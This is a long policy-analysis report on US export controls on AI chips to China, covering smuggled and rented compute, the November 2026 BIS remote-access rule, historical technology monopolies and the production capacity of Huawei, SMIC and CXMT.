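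### A frontier training run on smuggled chips

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, half the size of the run in the earlier examples, gives a sense of what the smuggled chips could do. Suppose it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and suppose the developer achieves 40% of that. The number of chips is then

n = 5 × 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000.

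The earlier examples assumed 30% utilization and 90 days, so the same run would have needed more chips under those assumptions, about 214,000.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about four and a half times 145,000 H100e, and even the low end of its interval is twice 145,000. On paper, then, smuggling has already supplied enough compute for a run of this size, and the controls would not have prevented such a run even if all lawful sales to China had stopped years ago.

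The comparison assumes that the smuggled chips still work and, more doubtfully, that one developer can use them together. At the median estimate of how many chips smugglers had brought into China, a single project would need 22% of them, and at the low estimate it would need half. Many dealers sell in small lots. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 300 H100s per order, the developer would need more than 480 orders. Large deals make this easier, especially deals for Blackwells, because about 58,000 of those chips would be enough.

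The developer would then have to put the chips in one place and connect them with fast networking. At the power consumption used earlier, they would draw about 185 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres shows 100,000 H100e at one site in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, so a site with 145,000 would have been the largest in the world for much of that winter. CSIS thought China could match a cluster of 100,000 chips in early 2025, which suggests it could manage the engineering.

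Smuggled chips may also be harder to keep running. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of them, though nobody outside China seems to know how well other engineers can maintain them. If a cluster mixed old and new chips, the faster ones would sit idle some of the time, because chips that share a training run have to wait for each other.

These difficulties make it unlikely that smuggled chips alone have supported a frontier training run. They matter much less for running models or for many smaller projects, which can use a few hundred or a few thousand chips wherever they are. They also shrink as training methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result falls sixfold a year, that result would take about 24,000 H100s after one year and 4,000 after two.

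### Why renting escaped the rules

Export controls traditionally apply to goods that cross a border or change hands. When a company in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and still belong to someone else. The company sends its data there and gets a trained model back. For this reason, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of where the largest machines are, warns that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

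The US government's interpretation of its export controls helped keep the gap open. BIS had advised that the controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible military use.

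Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest chip importers. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of capacity in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, according to S&P Global figures in The Korea Times.

ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that renting supplies more compute than smuggling. It added up China's compute by source, mostly as of the end of 2025:

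| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought lawfully from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

ChinaTalk calls the figure for rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". It is based on reports of particular data centres, with a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The American cloud companies that ChinaTalk asked would not say how much they sell to Chinese customers. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's models seem to need, also came to about 2.8 million H100e in total, which gives some support to the total but not to the breakdown by source.

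ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. This seems wrong, since chips in a training run constantly exchange data with each other but seldom with the developer. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The largest rented sites may suit a frontier training run better than smuggled chips, since they already have thousands of new chips in one place, with power and technical support.

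ChinaTalk's median estimates imply that smuggling and renting together roughly double the compute China would otherwise have. Under the delay formula from the previous section, that shortens China's wait for a given capability by roughly two to five months, depending on how fast methods improve and how fast its own compute grows. That is a large part of the lead over China, which has averaged seven months. The estimate is rough because the formula applies to a single project, and Chinese companies may not share their chips.

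### The November 2026 rule

The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 bases its licence requirement on the customer as well as the destination. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

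The rule also closes some indirect routes. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to customers that train or supply models for them. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the sale as needing a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

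The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad, which is unusual for an export control. An owner that starts using such chips to provide restricted access needs permission from BIS, and data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

To reduce smuggling, the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments every month. BIS will decide applications case by case, so how strict the rule is will depend on those decisions.

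The example run would use almost 200 times the threshold, so any data centre that rented out that much compute would clearly need a licence. A customer could stay below the threshold with 750 H100s and complete about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, again at 40% utilization. That is about two-thirds of what DeepSeek used for V3.2-Exp in 2025, and methods have improved since then. The rule therefore restricts frontier models far more than it restricts access to established capabilities.

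The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. A court that rejected that reading could reopen the gap unless Congress acted.

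Enforcement would be difficult even if the courts upheld the rule. American officials can't easily inspect a foreign company's customer accounts, so they depend on data centres to check who their customers are and on chip suppliers to ask the data centres about them. Officials' main threat is to deny a company future chips. That should work well on a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips, but less well on one that plans to make its money from the chips it already has.

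Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It had earlier opposed legislation to make location checks compulsory. The tool could help to reveal chips that have been diverted, but a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be, so checking its location does not show who is using it.

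The holders can cut off rented compute but not smuggled chips, because a data centre can close a customer's account, while a chip in China is out of reach. If the US government now cut off renting entirely, China would lose access to perhaps a third of its compute within months. It could keep any models it had already trained, and some companies would probably turn to smugglers. But no measure aimed at smuggling could remove as much compute from Chinese developers as quickly.

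### Chips that are already in use

By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation. Most of the rest were waiting to be installed. According to Epoch AI's customs analysis, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

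China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether smuggled and rented chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding both. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would raise this to between 8% and 9%. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, which also includes rented compute, is about 14%. The gap with the United States remains very large on every count, and Epoch AI doesn't think smuggling is likely to supply the millions of chips needed to narrow it significantly.

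If sales stopped, China's stock of chips would shrink only as they wore out. An AI chip typically lasts three to six years, though the exact figure is disputed. Most chips are also new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A buyer whose purchases had grown at that rate would have bought 60% of its computing power in the past year and 84% in the past two. The table shows how much of that buyer's computing power would be left if sales stopped and every chip failed at the same age.

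| Years after sales stop | If chips last three years | If chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% |
| 4 | 0% | 84% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Real chips fail more gradually. Many owners also replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but a state that couldn't buy newer ones would probably keep the old ones until they broke. The right-hand column may therefore be the better guide. On those figures, a halt would barely reduce the state's compute for three years, even if it made no chips of its own, had no stockpiled components to make into chips, and received no chips under the licences the US government has granted for sales to China.

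The state's share of the world's compute would fall much sooner. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year and the state's stayed the same, a share of 10% would drop to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. A government that wants to stay ahead would see results from a halt almost at once, provided it also prevented smuggling and renting.

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from a rival would be much less satisfied. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100e, and the example run needs 8% of that. If sales stopped for two years and chips lasted only three, China would still have more than 1.1 million H100e, and better methods would have made each of them more useful for a given task. For several years, a treaty that covered only new chips would therefore leave out most of the computing power China could use to break it. Inspectors would have to find and count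 the old chips too, including undeclared ones.

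## How long earlier technological monopolies lasted

A state that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for a few years, but eventually it has to make its own. How long that takes depends on how hard the technology is to copy. Countries that led in spinning machines, battleships, hydrogen bombs, computers and stealth aircraft kept their monopolies for anywhere from three to more than thirty years.

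These durations depend on how one defines the start and end of a monopoly. Here, a monopoly starts when the leader has a working product and ends when a rival has one that does the same job, even if the rival's product is much worse.

### Cotton machines and the people who knew them

In 1771 Richard Arkwright opened a mill in Derbyshire that spun cotton by water power. British law already restricted the emigration of skilled workers, and by the 1780s Parliament had also banned the export of textile machines and their plans.

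Americans tried to copy Arkwright's machines and failed. The merchant Moses Brown and his partners bought machinery based on Arkwright's design but couldn't get it to work, according to the New England Historical Society's *Flashback Photo*. Then Samuel Slater, an overseer in an English mill, memorised the details and sailed for America disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*. He arrived in 1789, and Brown's mill was running by 20 December 1790. After 19 years without a successful mill of this kind, the United States had one about a year after someone who knew the machines arrived.

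France sent spies and recruited English workmen, and British engineers set up many of its first cotton mills. War also helped mechanised spinning spread. Juhász (2014), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that it grew faster in the parts of the French Empire that Napoleon's blockade protected best from British competition. Export controls on finished AI chips may similarly protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition.

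Britain lifted its bans on emigration in 1824 and on exporting machinery in 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes that the policy had become contradictory and unenforceable. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure themselves against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research. British officials also kept worrying about artisans while the knowledge was increasingly in blueprints and machine tools. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016) reports that French mills stayed less productive than British ones, but that New England adopted some advanced machines before Lancashire did.

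### Battleships and hydrogen bombs

Britain's HMS Dreadnought made every other battleship obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Germany had been building warships for little more than a decade, and the admiral in charge of its navy resisted the extra cost. Germany still matched the new design within three to five years, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). German industry already had many of the necessary skills. The steelmaker Krupp, for example, produced 6-inch armour about as effective as 8-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

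The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, but the device was the size of a building and no aircraft could have carried it. Spies had helped the Soviet Union copy the atomic bomb in four years, but most historians think Soviet physicists worked out the crucial idea for the hydrogen bomb largely by themselves. The idea was to use radiation from an atomic explosion to compress separate fusion fuel. A Soviet aircraft dropped a bomb of this type on 22 November 1955, six months before the United States first dropped a hydrogen bomb from the air.

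Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968, so the delay after the American test ranged from three years to almost sixteen. Although the physics was the same for all of them, China went from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while France took eight and a half years. The length of the American monopoly therefore reflects the Soviet Union's particular capabilities more than the general difficulty of building a hydrogen bomb.

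### CoCom and Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods and enforced them under their own laws rather than a treaty. They could veto one another's requests for exceptions. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

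Soviet engineers built respectable computers of their own in the 1950s and 1960s. At the end of the 1960s, their government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead, partly to use IBM's software. IBM shipped the first of these machines in 1965. Soviet-bloc factories began producing compatible ones in about 1972, when IBM was already selling its next series.

A rival can keep copying products like this indefinitely without closing the gap, even though the leader's monopoly on each product ends. If the rival copies each product L years after it appears, and the performance of the leader's products doubles every d years, the leader's best product always performs 2^(L/d) times as well as the rival's. With a lag of seven years and a doubling every two years, it performs about 11 times as well.

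Chips were harder to copy than computers because a stolen chip design is useless without a factory that can make the chip. The Soviet Union bought a great deal of Western chipmaking equipment through front companies, but smuggled machines came without the maker's engineers or a reliable supply of spare parts. American estimates in the 1980s mostly put Soviet microelectronics between four and ten years behind.

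Submarine propellers give a clearer example of what control of equipment can do. Gilli and Gilli describe how a spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about making quiet American propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules and sold the Soviets machines that were accurate enough. Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, so analysts disagree about how much difference the sale made. The control on equipment had worked even after the Soviets got the information, but it failed because one company wanted the business.

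The Soviet lag in computing had causes besides CoCom's export controls. Soviet factories had weak incentives to innovate, and the decision to copy IBM took people and money away from domestic designs. The Soviet case is good evidence that a large state can stay behind in computing for decades, but much weaker evidence that export controls were the reason.

### Stealth aircraft

The United States put its first stealth combat aircraft, the F-117, into service in 1983. China's J-20 ended the American monopoly in 2017, after 34 years. The gap was only 12 years if measured from the F-22, the American fighter that the J-20 most resembles.

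Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon between 2007 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 stealth fighter still took about twenty years to develop, as long as the F-22 had. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior, with weak engines and features that made it easier to detect from the sides and rear.

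Since that verdict, China has fitted the J-20 with better engines of its own. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) put the fleet at perhaps 300 aircraft, though it called their stealth unproven. China clearly has its own stealth fighters, and they may be closer to American quality than they were in 2019.

The table includes EUV lithography for comparison. The clock for EUV starts in 2010, when ASML shipped its first pre-production machine.

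| Technology | Leader and rival | Period | Years | How the rival caught up | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, United States | 1771–1790 | 19 | A migrant expert | Function, then quality in some machines |
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, Germany | 1906 to 1909–1911 | 3–5 | Mostly its own industry | Quality |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, Soviet Union | 1952–1955 | 3 | Mostly independent work | Quality |
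| IBM System/360 | United States, Soviet bloc | 1965–1972 | 7 | Copying | Function |
| Leading-edge computing | The West, Soviet Union | 1965–1991 | 26 or more | It didn't | Neither |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, China | 1983–2017 | 34 | Spying, foreign parts and its own trials | Function, with quality in dispute |
| EUV lithography | ASML, everyone else | 2010–2026 | 16 or more | Nobody has yet | Neither |

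### Why some technologies are harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli think the main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components may interfere with each other, and n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 components form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most pairs never cause trouble, but engineers find many of the ones that do only by building and testing.

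They learn mostly tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and which nobody can fully write down. This knowledge is also spread across an organisation. Slater could remember the important parts of a cotton mill, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, America's newer stealth fighter, so a defector could bring only a small fraction of what a rival needed.

Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli report that the United States took ten years and more than $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material for its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and almost everyone who had made it in the 1980s had left. That is more than three times as long as the Soviet Union took to follow the first hydrogen bomb with its own. The Soviets were probably faster because a rival that can choose its own route has a much easier job than one that has to make an exact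 copy. They needed any bomb that worked, while the Americans had to reproduce one particular material.

The political scientist Robert Farley accepts much of this for stealth but doubts that it explains the contrast with battleships. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he points out that HMS Dreadnought recombined existing technologies, and that Japan and the United States had the idea first but built more slowly. He thinks a fairer modern comparison would be precision-guided munitions, which China seems to have mastered more effectively than stealth. On this view, copying frontier research was always harder than rearranging known parts, and imitation in general has not become harder.

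Farley also argues that the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether governments choose to pursue them. This fits the hydrogen bomb well. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) offers some further support. It attributes most of China's current military capabilities to the country's absorption of foreign technology, although it agrees that advanced technology is difficult to copy.

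His other objection is that Gilli and Gilli leave out export controls, intellectual property law and the arms trade. China developed the J-20 while Western governments refused to sell it weapons, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from a lack of tacit knowledge and how much from the refusal. The two probably reinforce each other. If know-how passes mainly between people who work together, keeping foreign engineers out of a rival's factories may slow the rival more than keeping blueprints secret.

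### Where EUV belongs

An EUV machine is much more like a stealth fighter than a spinning frame. Its laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70% of it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, and the mirrors have to be smooth to less than the width of an atom.

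Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues in Japan projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. In 1997 a group of American chip companies led by Intel began paying US national laboratories to develop the technology, and they had a full-scale prototype in 2001. ASML, which had joined the group, delivered research machines in 2006 and pre-production machines in 2010. But the light source was still far too weak for mass production, and chips made with EUV didn't reach customers in quantity until 2019, more than thirty years after the first images.

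A rival wouldn't have to repeat all of that. The pioneers didn't know whether EUV would work, and the industry kept finding ways to extend older lithography, which made the new machines less urgent. The 13 years from ASML's first research machines to chips in customers' hands are a better guide to how long the engineering takes after a successful prototype. Those years still include some work that ASML abandoned when it changed the type of light source.

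Nikon and Canon are the best evidence that EUV is hard to copy. Both had decades of experience in lithography and neither faced the restrictions that China does, yet both gave up on EUV. But they stopped because the likely profit didn't justify the cost, and a government that wants chips for its own security can ignore that calculation.

Unreliability is also less of a problem in an EUV machine than in a fighter jet. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. A lithography machine that breaks down every week is expensive and inconvenient, but it still prints wafers between breakdowns. A rival that accepts slow, unreliable machines could therefore end ASML's monopoly on EUV capability well before it could compete with ASML for customers.

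EUV lithography belongs with the long-lasting monopolies if we consider only its technology. It requires extreme precision and tacit knowledge. A spy inside ASML would get only part of that knowledge, because much of it is held by suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the laser.

### What the range can support

The durations range from three to 34 years, but their average would mean very little because there are only a few cases. These cases are well known because the technology mattered and a powerful rival wanted it, so monopolies that nobody tried to break are missing. The two durations marked "or more" are minimums, since the Soviet Union collapsed before it caught up and ASML still has no competitor.

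In every case where the monopoly ended, the rival gained at least the ability to do what the technology did. This fits the view of Rosenthal and Stern, in a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that secrecy and denial are "waning assets", partly because states industrialise and information spreads. But a government can infer very little from this about whether it has five years or twenty-five before a rival catches up.

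The length of a monopoly also has to be measured differently for a fixed invention than for a technology that keeps improving. A hydrogen bomb from 1955 could still destroy a city today, so the Soviet Union had to catch up only once. A computer from 1972 was soon obsolete, so rivals had to keep catching up. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, the monopoly that matters ends when a rival can make enough adequate chips by any method. If the holder only wants to stay ahead, it can lose its monopoly on one generation of machines after another and still keep its lead, as IBM did.

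The Soviet case may overstate how long a monopoly on AI chips would last, because China has a far larger place in the world's electronics industry than the Soviet Union had, and many more engineers who have worked for foreign chip companies. Gilli and Gilli would reply that China had similar advantages when it set out to copy the F-22, and still needed two decades.

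## How close China is to making its own advanced AI chips

China can weaken American leverage over AI by making enough adequate chips, even if it doesn't match ASML or Nvidia. Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. SMIC makes the silicon for them, and CXMT is starting to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three companies need equipment or parts that the United States and its allies restrict, and the worst shortage in 2026 is of memory.

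### Lithography without EUV

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about k × λ / NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide an angle of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so with k at 0.28 they print lines 40 nanometres wide. An EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33, so with the same k it prints lines about 11 nanometres wide.

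A factory without EUV can print one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps, or use printed lines as a template for finer ones. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, including Nvidia's A100 of 2020. The "7" names a generation, not the size of any part. But every extra exposure means more coating, etching and cleaning, and the new pattern has to line up with the old one to within a few nanometres. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, only 74% would survive.

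This method also limits how densely SMIC can pack transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase this density by only about 20%, and TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. A December 2025 Reuters investigation, reproduced in Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, described a prototype, finished in early 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, the prototype used parts from older ASML machines. The team included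 former ASML engineers, reportedly working under false names, and one source said the project would have been impossible without them. This fits the earlier evidence that know-how spreads mainly through people.

Estimates of when China's prototype EUV machine will be useful differ by a decade. Asia Times reports that Beijing aims to make chips with it in 2028, but that Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines until after 2030. ASML took 13 years to get from a research machine to chips in customers' hands, and at that pace the Shenzhen prototype would get there in 2038. China can probably go faster because it knows that the method works and has ASML's machines to copy. Outsiders can also be too pessimistic about China's progress. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that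 China would need "many, many years" even to generate EUV light.

In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, displayed a model of its next "dry" machine, which uses an older technology. Dry machines have no water between the lens and the wafer, which keeps their NA below 1, so they suit a chip's coarser layers. The company says its machines have helped make more than 10 million wafers, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Chinese dry machines would reduce the country's dependence on imports much more for ordinary chips than for AI chips.

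### Fabrication at SMIC

According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), SMIC's reported yield (the share of dies that work) on its 7-nanometre process was below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. If the gap were similar on the companies' newest processes, a SMIC wafer would have little more than a quarter as many working transistors as a TSMC wafer.

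Large dies make this worse. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, the yield formula from the first section gives about 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die, the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die, the size in its 2026 chip. Real yields may be higher because a designer can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest.

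Even so, SMIC probably has enough capacity for the AI chips that Huawei can currently finish. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% work, each wafer yields roughly 25 Ascend chips with two dies each, so 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies it started with about 20,000. Phone processors compete for the same wafers, and their smaller dies are more profitable to make.

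### High-bandwidth memory at CXMT

CXMT has become a serious maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. Its share of world DRAM revenue reached 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). It earned about 54 billion yuan that quarter after years of losses. Government money paid for its early factories, but earnings from the worldwide memory shortage now fund much of its expansion.

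HBM is much harder to make, because the manufacturer has to stack thin DRAM dies and connect them vertically, and one bad die can ruin a stack. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company was making it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships chips with its own brand of HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer. It also plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The design shows that Huawei has good engineers, but it doesn't show that anyone can manufacture the memory in volume.

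Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. One version of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR, probably uses a cheaper kind of memory found in phones. It moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT, the version with HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for the stage in which a model processes a user's request. That stage involves a lot of calculation for each byte of data, so slow memory matters less than it does when generating the answer.

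### Packaging and software

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls don't cover many of the tools for stacking dies. Huawei projects that performance will double with each of its next two generations of chips. Since SMIC's process will barely improve, most of that gain has to come from larger dies or from putting more of them in a package.

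Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. It started with phone chips in 2026 and expects to have its first stacked Ascend AI chip in 2030. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of small dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work, but with dies of 800 square millimetres only about 1% of stacks will. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in 2028, and its dies will be much denser.

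Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 chip, is rated at 76% of an H100's 16-bit speed, but DeepSeek's researchers got about 60% of an H100's performance from it. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed despite help from Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It later optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and in September 2026 announced that it was replacing Nvidia chips with Ascend in its infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative*. Software is probably the bottleneck China can remove fastest, because improving it takes customers and engineers rather than foreign machines.

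### How much Huawei produces

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis estimates Huawei's chip output from its memory supply, assuming that memory is the tightest constraint on production. It matches each source of memory to the chip that can use it, then counts how many chips the supply allows. The last column of the table is a separate calculation based on each chip's peak speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
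|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Phone-type memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at an estimated 1.5 million units, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's. Using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that to only 6%. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so the whole country produces perhaps 5% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

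Other figures support the unit count. The market researcher IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Nvidia shipped 678,000, which was 34% of the market, although Huang claims zero. In late 2025, McGuire estimated that Huawei's output in 2026 would be between just under 3% and 4% of Nvidia's, depending on how many chips Huawei could make.

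With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce much less. Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. The calculation uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adds 10% for XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, assumes Huawei gets about two-thirds to three-quarters of CXMT's output, and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip.

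In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to about 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much. Scarce memory will then still account for slightly more of the gap than weak chips, but Epoch AI expects weak chips to matter increasingly as Chinese memory production grows.

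The 1% figure leaves out the 950PR. With it included, chips with Chinese memory of either kind come to about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips like the 950PR, but the company could change them if HBM stays scarce.

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's shows the size of the American lead, but not whether China can reach a fixed danger threshold. Huawei's output for 2026 is about twice the 430,000 H100e needed for the frontier training run in the earlier examples. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the same result will take about 12,000 H100s in 2028. Huawei could make the equivalent in less than a week using Chinese HBM. Chinese factories are therefore far from ending the American lead in compute, but they can already make enough chips to reach most thresholds that American developers have passed.

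### When the foreign parts run out

Many of Huawei's past AI chips were only partly made in China. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which Huawei ordered through a front company. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Most of the 2024 chips had one die, while 653,000 of the 2025 chips had two, so Huawei needed about two million dies in total. TSMC's dies could have covered all of them, even if Huawei lost a fifth of those dies in packaging. SMIC surely made some Ascend dies, but Huawei's output through 2025 is weak evidence of what SMIC can produce.

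The memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and smuggled memory may have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

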